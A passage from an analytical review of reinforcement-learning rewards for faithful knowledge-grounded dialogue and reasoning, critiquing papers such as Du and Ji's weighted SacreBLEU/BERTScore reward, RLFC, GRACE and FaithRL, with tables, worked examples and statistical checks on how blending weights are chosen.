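The trained classifier then supplies the reward for PPO, and the KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, a copy of the dialogue model from before this training. Xue and colleagues call this copy the reference model, but it is unrelated to reference answers. The paper gives the total reward as the classifier's score plus the KL divergence. That would reward the policy for drifting away from the starting model, which is the opposite of the stated purpose, so the plus sign is presumably a mistake.

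On Wizard of Wikipedia, the scores before and after RLFC were:

| Measure | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 with the text | 46.51 → 47.23 | 68.46 → 70.44 | 73.67 → 75.21 |
| Q² | 55.55 → 59.14 | 76.08 → 80.25 | 79.38 → 82.01 |
| BLEU with the reference | 27.09 → 25.43 | 53.32 → 55.42 | 54.45 → 54.60 |
| Token F1 with the reference | 60.83 → 59.26 | 76.18 → 75.25 | 79.72 → 80.11 |
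| ROUGE-L with the reference | 7.83 → 6.24 | 30.82 → 31.24 | 36.90 → 37.02 |

The first two rows measure faithfulness, and their scores rise for every model here and on CMU_DoG. The paper also reports gains on three entailment metrics of its own, but the researchers fine-tuned them on the same three datasets as the reward model, so those gains may mean only that the policy learned to satisfy its reward. Q² is better evidence because it works differently.

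Xue and colleagues conclude that RLFC alone degrades dialogue quality, but their figures only partly support this. Overlap with the reference answers fell in four of 18 comparisons, which covered three overlap measures, three model sizes and two datasets. Three of those four drops were for the smallest model on Wizard of Wikipedia. The scores are also odd, since a token F1 of 60.83 and a ROUGE-L of 7.83 would mean that the replies share most of their words with the references but hardly ever in the same order. The direction of the changes is probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

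Three human raters judged 100 replies per dataset from each version of GPT-2 Large and found little harm. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the share of replies they considered consistent with the text rose from 65% to 69%, and the share they considered coherent with the conversation rose from 88% to 91%. On CMU_DoG, consistency rose from 69% to 74% and coherence from 86% to 87%. With 100 replies, sampling error is about five points either way for the consistency figures, so this test could not have detected a small gain or loss.

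The loss in the smallest model, GPT-2 Medium, was also reversible with further training on the reference replies. The paper's other method, K-DIAL, adds extra layers to the network, trains them on the names, dates and other entities in the reference replies, and then fine-tunes the rest of the network on the full replies. When the researchers applied K-DIAL after RLFC, all three of the model's overlap scores ended slightly above where they had started.

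### Supported, but not an answer

The reward R(K, u) does not take the conversation history as input. In the paper's example, a user asks what type of music came out in the 1980s and suggests pop. According to the knowledge text, disco fell out of fashion early in the decade, and post-disco, Italo disco, Euro disco and dance-pop became more popular. Before RLFC, the model answers that the popular music of the 1980s was disco, which contradicts the text. After RLFC, it replies that disco was the most popular music *before* the 1980s.

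Xue and colleagues present this as a correction and call the reply more natural than K-DIAL's, which lists the four genres. But the user asked about the 1980s, and only K-DIAL's list answers the question. The RLFC reply also isn't fully supported, because a style can be in fashion without being the most popular. A classifier that is given only the text and the reply cannot penalize the change of subject.

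With a reward like this, the safest reply to whatever the user asks is a close copy of the text. The starting model's tendency to answer questions keeps the policy on the subject, and the KL penalty helps to preserve that tendency. This may be why the raters still found the replies coherent, and it suggests that longer training or a weaker penalty would do more harm. Baheti and colleagues observe that knowledge-grounded models sometimes copy the text verbatim, and their reward adds scores for fluency, engagement and diversity to the faithfulness score.

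A model could also fail by giving empty replies, but this doesn't seem to have happened with RLFC. The share of replies with checkable information rose in all six combinations of model and dataset, at least by one of the paper's own metrics. The labels reward replies that use the text, so an empty reply like "Sounds good" should earn little.

### Accuracy alone

An accuracy reward has the opposite weakness. Suppose a model writes out four reasoning steps before each answer, and training samples three attempts at one question:

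| Attempt | Answer | Steps the text supports | Advantage, accuracy only | Advantage, accuracy plus share of supported steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 4 of 4 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| B | right | 2 of 4 | 0.71 | 0 |
| C | wrong | 4 of 4 | −1.41 | −1.22 |

The numbers are made up but follow the GRPO formula, with a right answer worth 1 and a wrong one worth 0. When only accuracy is rewarded, training reinforces B exactly as much as A, even though B filled the gaps from memory. Adding the step score stops training from reinforcing B.

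*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a collection of reasoning traces with a faithfulness label for each step, contains a real case of B. (These are not the Pham and colleagues who trained against MiniCheck.) Qwen3.5-27B had to name the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorovic's team has its headquarters. Its explanation placed the club in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and its answer, Stockholm Arlanda, was correct. Bromma is in Stockholm, but that fact appears nowhere in the passages.

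In GRACE, 49.5% of the human-labelled traces with at least one unfaithful step still reach the right answer. That figure probably doesn't describe ordinary model output, because the researchers chose traces on which automatic judges had disagreed. Some of these traces contain a misreading that the model later corrects, which is a much smaller problem than answering from memory.

### What GRACE measured

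Pham, Le and Luu then trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO on four question-answering datasets. Two require the model to connect facts across several passages, and the other two contain logic questions from exams. In the first setup, the reward was the token F1 between the model's final answer and the correct one, minus 1 if the output lacked numbered steps or a final answer. In the second, they added to this reward the share of steps that a separate 4-billion-parameter checker labelled faithful. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, judged the faithfulness of the trained models' steps.

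| Model | Reward | F1, logic | F1, several passages | Faithfulness, Qwen judge | Faithfulness, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | before training | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | F1 only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | F1 and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | before training | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | F1 only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B | F1 and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
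| 8B | before training | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | F1 only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | F1 and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

The F1 reward made the smallest model (1.7B) much more accurate on questions about several passages, but its faithfulness fell by about four points under one judge and three under the other. The 8B model's faithfulness fell less, and the 4B model's rose slightly. The paper reports only one figure for each setup, so differences of a point or so may be noise. The fall at 1.7B is the most convincing because it is the largest and appears under both judges.

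Adding the step score raised faithfulness and accuracy at every size. The gain in faithfulness may be somewhat inflated, because the checker was trained on labels that automatic judges agreed on, and those judges came from the same two model families as the final evaluators. The policy may have learned to produce what those model families rate highly. That doesn't explain why accuracy rose too. In the 4B run, the F1 score on the training questions levelled off at 0.62 to 0.64 with the F1 reward alone but reached 0.65 to 0.66 with both rewards, perhaps partly because the step scores can still differ when every attempt at a question gets the same F1.

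### Small reasoning models

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. These models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer a question about a supplied text. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the text supported the final answer and each sentence of the chain. On NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, 67.4% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B were faithful, but only 6% of its chains had no unfaithful sentences. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 92% and 28%.

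Requiring a flawless chain is strict, since a chain of 20 sentences has only a 12% chance of passing if each sentence has a 90% chance of being faithful. Counting only the sentences that mattered most for the answer raises the two chain figures to 39% and 53%, still well below the figures for the answers.

The paper's main claim about accuracy rewards is based on training curves for the DeepSeek model on NewsQA. As GRPO rewarded correct answers, the answers became more faithful while the share of flawless chains fell. But if that share started at the 6% above, it can't have fallen by more than six points. The share also drops when chains get longer, even if the sentences are no worse, and the paper doesn't report the share of unfaithful sentences after GRPO.

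Its results for final answers are more detailed, and they don't all point the same way. Each cell gives answer faithfulness and then accuracy (F1), averaged over five datasets:

| Model | Before training | GRPO, correctness only | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

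With a reward based on correctness, Qwen3-1.7B lost eight points of faithfulness and gained almost nothing in accuracy. The DeepSeek model gained eleven points of faithfulness, but its accuracy fell by six, which is a strange result given the reward. The claim that such a reward makes answers more faithful holds for only one of the three models.

FaithRL, the paper's own method, also rewards the faithfulness of each sentence. If the answer is wrong, every token gets −1. If it is right, each faithful sentence gets 1 and each unfaithful one −1, before deductions for repetition. (*MedAgent-R1* (2026), a system for medical questions, checks faithfulness first and withholds the accuracy reward if the check fails.) When the checker finds an unfaithful sentence, training also cuts the chain just before it and has the model continue from there. Without this step, the DeepSeek model's answers were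 only 67.2% faithful, barely better than before training.

The step reward, like RLFC, can favor sentences supported by the text even when they leave the reasoning incomplete. In one training example, the question was whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The model repeatedly restated who directed which film and gave both birth dates, but its chain never compared the dates. Nearly every sentence could still earn a reward because the text supported it, so Nie and colleagues deduct points for sentences that repeat earlier ones.

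The researchers tested whether unfaithful steps do harm when the answer is right by having GPT-5.2 write new questions designed to trigger the same mistakes. They kept whichever of five questions caused the most errors. The DeepSeek model failed 59% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B failed 49%, though selecting the worst question inflates these rates. On a test set of such questions, the models trained only on correctness still did better than the untrained ones. For the DeepSeek model, 52.9% of answers were faithful with this training and 40.5% without it. So the test shows that unfaithful steps are a warning sign, but not that the correctness reward made the models more fragile.

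### From reasoning steps to dialogue replies

Both studies use single questions with short, definite answers, and their clearest evidence of harm concerns reasoning steps. Nie and colleagues say their results don't establish that FaithRL works for dialogue. The basic argument still carries over to dialogue because it doesn't depend on the format, and it applies directly to a dialogue system that reasons before it replies.

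The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to dialogue. A FaithDial reply is short and has no intermediate steps, so any unsupported claim the model adds from memory appears in the reply itself and will usually lower its BLEU or ROUGE-L. An accuracy reward therefore gives some protection against hallucination in dialogue, as long as the reference is faithful. Du and Ji provide a more direct test than either study of reasoning, because they trained dialogue models on each metric separately as a comparison for their weighted sum.

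### When the two goals conflict

Whether an accuracy reward makes a model less faithful depends on which replies score higher *for the same prompt*. Training shifts the model toward whichever source, its memory or the text, gives answers that agree with the reference more often. This may explain an apparent puzzle in Nie and colleagues' data. Before training, 21% of the DeepSeek model's sentences were unfaithful when its answer was right and 41% when it was wrong. Rewarding right answers ought therefore to favor faithful reasoning, but these figures combine easy and hard questions, while GRPO compares only attempts at the same question, where the link between accuracy and faithfulness may be much weaker.

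For dialogue, the quality of the reference replies probably matters most. Training a policy to match the replies in Wizard of Wikipedia teaches it to invent things, while training it to match FaithDial's rewritten replies keeps it closer to the source text. Faithfulness and accuracy should also improve together when the model could not have learned the answer in pretraining, such as a rule that changed last month, because it can then answer reliably only by reading the text.

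A response can also be faithful but inaccurate when the text is long, as in MultiDoc2Dial, because the model can rely on the wrong part of it. The two rewards also conflict when the text doesn't contain the answer but the reference response gives one anyway. An accuracy reward then favors a guess over an honest "I don't know", because only the guess could match the reference.

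## How does a weighted sum of the two rewards work, and what did it achieve?

A weighted sum gives each reply one score for agreement with the reference answer and another for similarity to the knowledge text, then adds the two using fixed weights. Du and Ji expected each score to make up for a weakness in the other. Similarity to the text should discourage the model from making things up, and agreement with the reference should steer it toward the right part of a long passage. Earlier systems often learned to find that part from annotations of the relevant span, which are expensive to collect.

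They also objected to supervised fine-tuning itself. During fine-tuning, the model always predicts the next token of a human reply from the human-written tokens before it. In use, it has to continue from its own tokens, including any mistakes, which it was not trained to do. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Reinforcement learning reduces it because the model trains on replies it has sampled itself.

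### The reward and the training run

For a reply y, a reference answer y* and a knowledge text K, the reward is

R = w₁ × SacreBLEU(y, y*) + w₂ × BERTScore(y, K),  with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

The blending weight therefore sets the whole balance between the two rewards. Du and Ji fitted it to one expert's judgments of 25 pairs of replies per dataset and got 0.04 for MultiDoc2Dial and 0.92 for FaithDial. Nominally, one policy was trained almost entirely for accuracy and the other almost entirely for faithfulness, but it is uncertain which was which because it is unclear which metric the weight multiplies.

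The policy receives the reward at the last token of the reply. To assign credit to earlier tokens, PPO uses its value network, which predicts after every token how much reward is still to come. If V(sₜ) is the prediction for the text so far, rₜ the reward for the next token, γ a discount on later rewards and λ a setting between 0 and 1, the advantage of that token is

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …,  where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

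In the simplest case (γ = 1, λ = 0), only the first term remains. If the prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.58 when the policy adds a token, that token has an advantage of 0.08, even though the reward comes twenty tokens later. The KL penalty, by contrast, applies at every token, and its strength adjusts automatically during training.

The policy is T5-base, a Google language model with about 220 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Du and Ji first fine-tuned it for ten passes over the reference answers, using 21,453 training examples for MultiDoc2Dial and 18,357 for FaithDial. The policy and the value network both started from this fine-tuned model and differed only in their last layer. PPO then ran for 10,000 updates. Every 100 updates, they scored the policy on the validation set, keeping the version with the highest total for accuracy and faithfulness. Du and Ji list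 two limitations: the method needs a good starting policy and a lot of GPU memory.

### Results on the two datasets

The comparison includes the supervised model and the strongest published system for each dataset. For MultiDoc2Dial, that system is R3, which finds 100 candidate passages, reranks them and writes its reply from the best ten. For FaithDial, it is T5-CTRL, which adds control tokens to the input to indicate how closely the model should follow the text and whether it should avoid a personal voice. The "learned reward" rows show PPO runs in which a trained classifier replaced the weighted sum.

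| Dataset | Method | SacreBLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Token F1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDoc2Dial | Supervised | 25.38 | 41.13 | 91.10 | 51.61 | 209.22 |
| MultiDoc2Dial | R3 | 31.10 | 41.40 | – | – | – |
| MultiDoc2Dial | PPO, learned reward | 30.51 | 42.56 | 90.66 | 47.05 | 210.78 |
| MultiDoc2Dial | PPO, weighted sum | 31.15 | 43.28 | 91.45 | 51.81 | 217.69 |
| FaithDial | Supervised | 13.69 | 39.58 | 95.13 | 75.49 | 223.89 |
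| FaithDial | T5-CTRL | 13.75 | 38.57 | 94.42 | 70.91 | 217.65 |
| FaithDial | PPO, learned reward | 11.87 | 36.75 | 92.06 | 52.05 | 192.73 |
| FaithDial | PPO, weighted sum | 12.75 | 36.98 | 98.79 | 94.71 | 243.23 |

The first two metrics compare the reply with the reference, and the next two compare it with the knowledge text.

On MultiDoc2Dial, the weighted sum raised all four scores over supervised training. Nearly all of the gain was in accuracy, with SacreBLEU up 5.77 and ROUGE-L up 2.15. The faithfulness scores rose less, BERTScore by 0.35 and token F1 by 0.20. Those increases could easily be noise, since the paper gives one figure per method and no margin of error. The results fit Du and Ji's explanation that the reference answer helps the model find the relevant part of a long passage, but they are weaker evidence that the model became more faithful. Its narrow win over R3 also means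 little, because R3 had to search for its passages while Du and Ji gave their model the correct one.

On FaithDial, faithfulness improved at the expense of accuracy. Token F1 rose by 19.22 and BERTScore by 3.66, while SacreBLEU fell by 0.94 and ROUGE-L by 2.60. Du and Ji attribute this to the model learning to copy the knowledge text, which in FaithDial contains little besides the information needed for the answer. The average F1 of 94.71 supports this explanation. Because F1 combines precision and recall, it can be that high only if the replies contain, on average, at least 90% of the words in the knowledge text. Accuracy fell only slightly, presumably because the text also contains many of the words in the reference answer.

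A reply like this can fail as conversation even when the supplied knowledge supports every word. In an example from *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025), a model repeats the knowledge it was given and ignores the user's greeting.

An untrained program that returned the knowledge text unchanged would probably get the highest total on FaithDial. It would score 100 on both BERTScore and token F1, so it would need just over 43 points from SacreBLEU and ROUGE-L combined to beat the trained policy's total of 243.23. The trained policy, which is already close to copying, gets almost 50 from those two metrics.

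### The learner's permit

Du and Ji use a question from MultiDoc2Dial to illustrate the benefit of combining the metrics. A user asks whether people over 18 can drive unsupervised on a learner permit. The passage opens with the rule that no permit holder of any age may drive without a licensed supervisor aged 21 or older, then covers motorcycles and lists roads in and around New York City where learners may not drive at all. The human reference is "No. Learner permit holders of any age can't drive without a supervising driver."

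| Model | Reply | Marked as |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | "Yes", then the rule about a supervisor, then part of the aside on motorcycles | unfaithful, wrong part of the text |
| PPO, accuracy only | the ban on driving in New York City parks | wrong part of the text |
| PPO, faithfulness only | "Yes." | unfaithful |
| PPO, weighted sum | "No", then the rule about a supervisor | no fault |

The last reply is clearly the best, but the reward hardly explains why it begins with the right word. Six of its 27 words also occur in the reference. Replacing "No" with "Yes" would leave five matching words and make the answer wrong. Neither version shares a run of four words with the reference, so unsmoothed BLEU would be zero for both, and smoothing would separate them only slightly. BERTScore would probably change very little, since only one of nearly thirty tokens differs. The supervised model had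 also found the rule, and its main mistake was the opening word. Without more examples, it's hard to tell whether the weighted sum taught the policy to answer yes-or-no questions correctly or whether it got this one right by chance.

The two single-metric replies are also puzzling because each looks like the product of the other reward. "Yes." has almost no similarity to a long passage, so a policy trained only on similarity to the passage should learn to write something longer. In the accounting example, the policy labelled faithfulness-only replies "Ah, accounting is called the language of business." By hand calculation, that reply has a BLEU of about 0.54 with the reference and a token F1 of 0.30 with the passage. The reply labelled accuracy-only is four times as long, with a BLEU of 0.21 and an F1 of 0.78. The labels may have been swapped, although two examples are too few to be sure.

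### Was the combination necessary?

Du and Ji trained three more policies for each dataset. Two used one metric each, and the third used a weighted sum of both, with the weight chosen by searching for the best validation score. It is unclear what the weight multiplies, so matching each set of scores to a reward is unsafe, but some conclusions hold whichever way they match.

On MultiDoc2Dial, two of these three policies also beat the supervised model on all four metrics, so at least one of the single-metric rewards was enough. The better single-metric policy reached a total of at least 217.11, compared with 217.69 for the weighted sum. With one run per setting, that difference is too small to show that combining the metrics helped. Most of the improvement seems to come from training with PPO on an overlap metric, regardless of which one.

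The choice mattered far more on FaithDial, where the other three totals were 195.58, 229.40 and 240.82. But none of the four policies matched the supervised model's SacreBLEU of 13.69, and the best reached 13.30. Even the policy rewarded only for SacreBLEU scored lower on it than the model it started from. One possible reason is that Du and Ji picked the final version of each policy by its total score, which favors copying. Another is that the reward scored replies one at a time, while SacreBLEU on a test set normally pools the counts from all replies. The way replies were generated may also have contributed, since the reward scored sampled replies but the test replies came from beam search, which looks for high-probability replies.

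On one dataset, rewarding a single metric did nearly as well on every measure as the weighted sum. On the other, rewarding accuracy alone didn't raise the accuracy score it targeted. The paper's conclusion that a single metric does well on only one dimension is therefore too simple.

### A reward model that was 96% accurate

For the runs with a learned reward, Du and Ji trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to tell reference answers from the supervised model's replies, and used its score as the reward. The classifier received the dialogue history, the knowledge text and one reply, and half of its training examples were reference answers. On test data, it was right 89% of the time for MultiDoc2Dial and 96% for FaithDial. The more accurate classifier produced the worse policy, which has the lowest score on every metric in the main table for FaithDial.

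Du and Ji suspect that the classifier relied on shortcuts, such as the overlap between the reply and the knowledge text. FaithDial's editors had instructions to paraphrase, whereas the supervised model's replies share many words with the text. A classifier could therefore identify many human replies by their lower overlap, regardless of whether they answer the user. A policy trained to score well on such a classifier would reduce its overlap, and token F1 did fall from 75.49 to 52.05.

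High accuracy on the supervised model's replies is also weak evidence of how well the classifier will score the unfamiliar replies that the policy produces later in training. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning from human feedback in general: better reward models don't always yield better language models.

This policy may not be as bad as its scores in the table suggest. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues took a token F1 of 55.8 on FaithDial as a welcome sign of less copying, so this policy's 52.05 could mean that it paraphrases well. Its SacreBLEU and ROUGE-L scores also fell, which counts against that explanation, but good paraphrasing would lower those scores too.

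Du and Ji describe their weighted sum as an inexpensive approximation to a reward model trained on human preferences. This experiment doesn't test that claim, because the RoBERTa classifier was trained to recognize reference answers, without any preference comparisons.

### How much the evaluation can show

SacreBLEU and BERTScore are also used as the reward, so an increase in either shows only that training raised the reward. ROUGE-L and token F1 provide only limited independent evidence because they also count shared words. A copied sentence scores well on both BERTScore and token F1 for the same reason.

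Nandwani and colleagues tested how well BERTScore identifies faithful replies in BEGIN, a collection of labelled model replies, by comparing each reply with its document. At the cutoff that worked best on separate development data, BERTScore found 67.3% of the faithful replies, but only 45.9% of the replies it accepted were faithful. Its accuracy was 73.9%, slightly below the roughly 77% achieved by rejecting every reply. A faithfulness reward built on BERTScore can therefore give high scores to many unfaithful replies.

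Du and Ji could have checked their policies with an entailment classifier or the FaithDial critic, which had been available since 2022. They also report no human evaluation of the trained policies. Their expert compared replies by two OpenAI models before training and never judged a reply from T5. The abstract's claim that the method "can compete with" supervised baselines is reasonable for these automatic scores, but the conclusion's claim that it outperforms them goes beyond the evidence, at least for FaithDial.

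A measure of copying would have helped as well. *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023) uses one called Density, based on the squared lengths of the passages that a reply copies from the text. Because of the squaring, one run of 30 copied words counts far more than ten runs of three. Calculated by hand as the sum of squares divided by the length of the reply, Density is about 29 for the near-verbatim copy in the accounting example and about 6 for the human answer, even though both use only words from the text.

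Baheti and colleagues, whose reward also adds several scores together, did measure Density on FaithDial. Their training method, A-LoL, copied less than imitation did, so a summed reward doesn't inevitably lead to copying. But the reward alone doesn't explain this result, because A-LoL also copied less than other reward-based training methods in the same comparison.

The concern about overlap metrics also applies outside question answering. Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), who study summaries of conversations with several speakers, argue that optimizing for ROUGE and BERTScore favors imitating the surface features of the references over improving faithfulness.

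### Why equal weights are not equal

Adding two metrics also creates a problem of scale. Training depends on how replies to the same prompt differ in reward, so a metric's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies between those replies. Suppose SacreBLEU (accuracy), divided by 100, typically varies by 0.10 between replies and BERTScore (faithfulness) by 0.02. With weights of 0.5 each, these differences change the reward by 0.05 and 0.01, so accuracy has five times the influence of faithfulness. Weights of 1/6 for SacreBLEU and 5/6 for BERTScore would balance them.

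These two spreads are made up, but BERTScore does tend to vary little. *HybriDialogue* (2022), which introduced a dataset of conversations based on tables and text, reports that systems differed more noticeably in SacreBLEU than in BERTScore. *RECOM* (2026) compared models' answers to open-ended Reddit questions with human answers and found BERTScores between 85.3 and 86.6. Answers paired at random with the wrong human answers still scored 84.2. Almost any English reply would therefore get most of a BERTScore of 86, and adding the same constant to every reply's reward doesn't help the policy learn which replies are better.

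The designers of *BERTScore* offer a rescaled version, which removes this floor b:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b).

They estimate b by scoring a million pairs of unrelated sentences. They point out that rescaling only makes scores more readable and doesn't change how the metric ranks systems. That is true when BERTScore is used alone, but in a weighted sum rescaling changes the balance between the two metrics. With b at 0.842, it multiplies every difference by about 6.3, so the typical difference of 0.02 becomes 0.13 and BERTScore has slightly more influence than SacreBLEU at equal weights. Mixing units could distort the balance far more, because SacreBLEU normally runs from 0 to 100 and BERTScore usually stays below 1. Adding the raw outputs of the two programs would give SacreBLEU a hundred times its intended weight.

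A blending weight of 0.92 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the spreads. If the spreads are 0.02 and 0.10, as above, a weight of 0.92 on BERTScore makes faithfulness count about 2.3 times as much as accuracy. The same weight on SacreBLEU makes accuracy count nearly 60 times as much as faithfulness. The copying on FaithDial fits the first reading better, but this is only an inference.

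GRPO normally adds the rewards before dividing by their standard deviation, so the division doesn't solve the problem. If the two metrics in the example are uncorrelated, the combined advantage has a correlation of 0.98 with SacreBLEU and only 0.20 with BERTScore. *MO-GRPO* (2025) normalizes each reward separately before adding them, which would make both correlations about 0.71. But if all the replies are about equally faithful, normalizing magnifies small differences that may be mostly noise. *DVAO* (2026) instead gives more weight to rewards that vary more within a group of replies, and tests this on mathematics and tool use.

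Even with matched scales, one goal may be easier to reach than the other. According to *GDPO* (2026), when one objective is much easier, the model often concentrates on it whatever the weights are. FaithDial looks like such a case, because the policy can raise BERTScore by copying a text of about 27 tokens from its input, while raising SacreBLEU requires matching the one paraphrase, out of many possible, that a particular editor wrote. A larger weight on accuracy might therefore have done little to stop the copying.

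## How can expert judgements and demonstrations set the balance?

Grid search, the usual way to choose a blending weight, trains a policy at each of several weights and keeps the one with the best validation score. Du and Ji object that this takes a lot of computing and can overfit the validation set. It is also somewhat circular, because their validation score adds up accuracy and faithfulness metrics, which already requires deciding how much each metric should count.

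Du and Ji use a person's judgments to fix the weight before training. If the weight could change during training, the quickest way to raise the reward would be to put all the weight on whichever metric already scored higher. With a SacreBLEU of 0.14 and a BERTScore of 0.95, ignoring SacreBLEU would raise the reward a great deal without improving the replies.

### Fitting a weight to 25 comparisons

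For each dataset, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo each wrote 25 replies after seeing one worked example. An expert in natural language processing compared the replies in pairs, in shuffled order. Du and Ji then scored the same replies using the blended reward at different weights, and kept the weight that gave the highest Pearson correlation with the expert's judgements. This measure is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together in a perfect linear relationship, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

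In their example, a user says that Chevrolet is their favorite car brand and asks whether the system knows it. According to the knowledge text, Chevrolet made the Chevy II/Nova in five generations, for the model years 1962 to 1979 and 1985 to 1988. One reply says that the brand dates from the early 1900s and also made the Corvette, the Camaro and the Impala. The other gives the five generations "between 1962 and 1988". Calculated by hand, the token F1 with the text is 0.32 for the first reply and 0.46 for the second. A judge could reasonably prefer either reply, since the first adds facts from memory and the second omits a five-year gap in production.

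The fitted weight was 0.04 for MultiDoc2Dial (correlation 0.2278) and 0.92 for FaithDial (correlation 0.2865). The procedure used 50 judgments in all and no training runs.

Du and Ji call these judgments "demonstrations", but the term more often means examples of good replies written by people. Such examples provide different information from a comparison, which shows only which of two replies is better, when both may be bad.

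### What a comparison reveals about the weight

Let A be the accuracy score, F the faithfulness score and w the weight on faithfulness. (Du and Ji's own coefficient may be the weight on accuracy instead.) The reward is

R = (1 − w)A + wF,

and the difference in reward between two replies is

ΔR = (1 − w)ΔA + wΔF.

Suppose the first reply scores 0.10 lower on accuracy and 0.04 higher on faithfulness than the second. Then ΔR = −0.10 + 0.14w, which is positive only if w is above 0.10/0.14, or about 0.714. The weight should therefore be above 0.714 if the expert prefers the first reply and below it if the expert prefers the second. Each judgment gives only an upper or lower bound on the weight.

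Here are five made-up pairs, starting with that one. The differences are the first reply's score minus the second's.

| Pair | ΔA | ΔF | Expert prefers | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.04 | first | above 0.714 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.06 | first | above 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.12 | 0.03 | second | below 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.03 | first | any |
| 5 | −0.06 | 0.04 | second | below 0.60 |

Pair 4 can't help decide the weight, because both metrics score the same reply higher. If the expert had preferred the other reply, no weight between 0 and 1 could have reproduced that choice. The expert might have made it because of tone, for instance, which neither metric measures.

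Pairs 1 and 5 contradict each other, so no weight fits all five judgments. Any weight from 0.25 to 0.60 or from 0.714 to 0.80 reproduces four of them, while weights between those ranges reproduce only three. On this evidence, a designer could defend either 0.4 or 0.75. One more comparison might decide between them, but a single careless judgment might lead to the wrong choice.

Only pairs where the metrics disagree affect the weight in this way. If SacreBLEU and BERTScore disagreed on half of Du and Ji's pairs, each fitted weight would depend on about a dozen judgments. Mixed units would also shift the thresholds. With SacreBLEU out of 100 and BERTScore out of 1, the first threshold would move from 0.714 to 0.996.

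### Could the correlations be chance?

With 25 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that unrelated data would give a value that far from zero only 5% of the time. Both of Du and Ji's correlations are well below that. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated by hand, run from about −0.18 to 0.57 for MultiDoc2Dial and from −0.12 to 0.61 for FaithDial. If the true correlation were 0.25, a study would need about 120 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

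Even this is too favourable, because Du and Ji chose each weight for having the highest correlation. If the expert had tossed a coin for every pair and the differences in the two metrics were uncorrelated, the best weight would still reach a correlation of about 0.12 on average. By a rough hand calculation, it would match or exceed the reported correlation in about 27% of such searches for MultiDoc2Dial and 17% for FaithDial.

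The correlations are also small in practice. If the expert's choices and the reward's choices each split about evenly between first and second replies, a correlation of r means they agree on about (1 + r)/2 of the pairs. That would be 61% for MultiDoc2Dial and 64% for FaithDial, compared with 50% for guessing. Du and Ji report the correlation only at the best weight, so it is unclear how much worse weighting the two rewards equally would have been.

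Another problem is that the expert judged replies unlike those of the trained policy, and more pairs of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Both Chevrolet replies paraphrase the text loosely. If most of the other pairs were similar, the expert had little chance to mark down a copied reply, yet the FaithDial policy ended up copying nearly all of the text. The closer of two loose paraphrases may well be better, but that doesn't mean the closest possible reply is best.

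### The fitted weight against other weights

A weight that fits the expert poorly could still train a good policy, so the more direct test is to train with other weights. Du and Ji did this with each metric alone and with a weight from grid search. This table compares the fitted weight with whichever of the other three settings had the highest total:

| Dataset | Weight | SacreBLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Token F1 | Total |
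|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDoc2Dial | fitted (0.04) | 31.15 | 43.28 | 91.45 | 51.81 | 217.69 |
| MultiDoc2Dial | best other | 29.59 | 44.32 | 91.55 | 52.19 | 217.65 |
| FaithDial | fitted (0.92) | 12.75 | 36.98 | 98.79 | 94.71 | 243.23 |
| FaithDial | best other | 13.30 | 36.94 | 98.30 | 92.28 | 240.82 |

On MultiDoc2Dial, the fitted weight beat its nearest rival by only 0.04 points on a total of more than 217, and it scored lower on three of the four metrics. On FaithDial, it won by 2.41 points. Token F1 contributed a gain of 2.43, and the differences on the other three metrics nearly cancelled out. The policy with the fitted weight apparently copied even more of the text than its nearest rival, and copying more raises the total.

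Fitting the weights to 50 expert judgments saved many training runs and produced weights about as good as those from grid search, at least by the paper's own total. Du and Ji call it surprising that the fitted weights scored higher, and conclude that a few expert judgments help the reward generalize. But grid search picks the weight with the highest total on validation data, so it should also do well on that total in the test. If it scores lower, the likely reasons are that the grid skipped good weights, that the validation and test sets differ, or that results vary from run to run. With one run per weight, a margin of 0.04 doesn't show that any of these happened.

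### Nine weights instead of one

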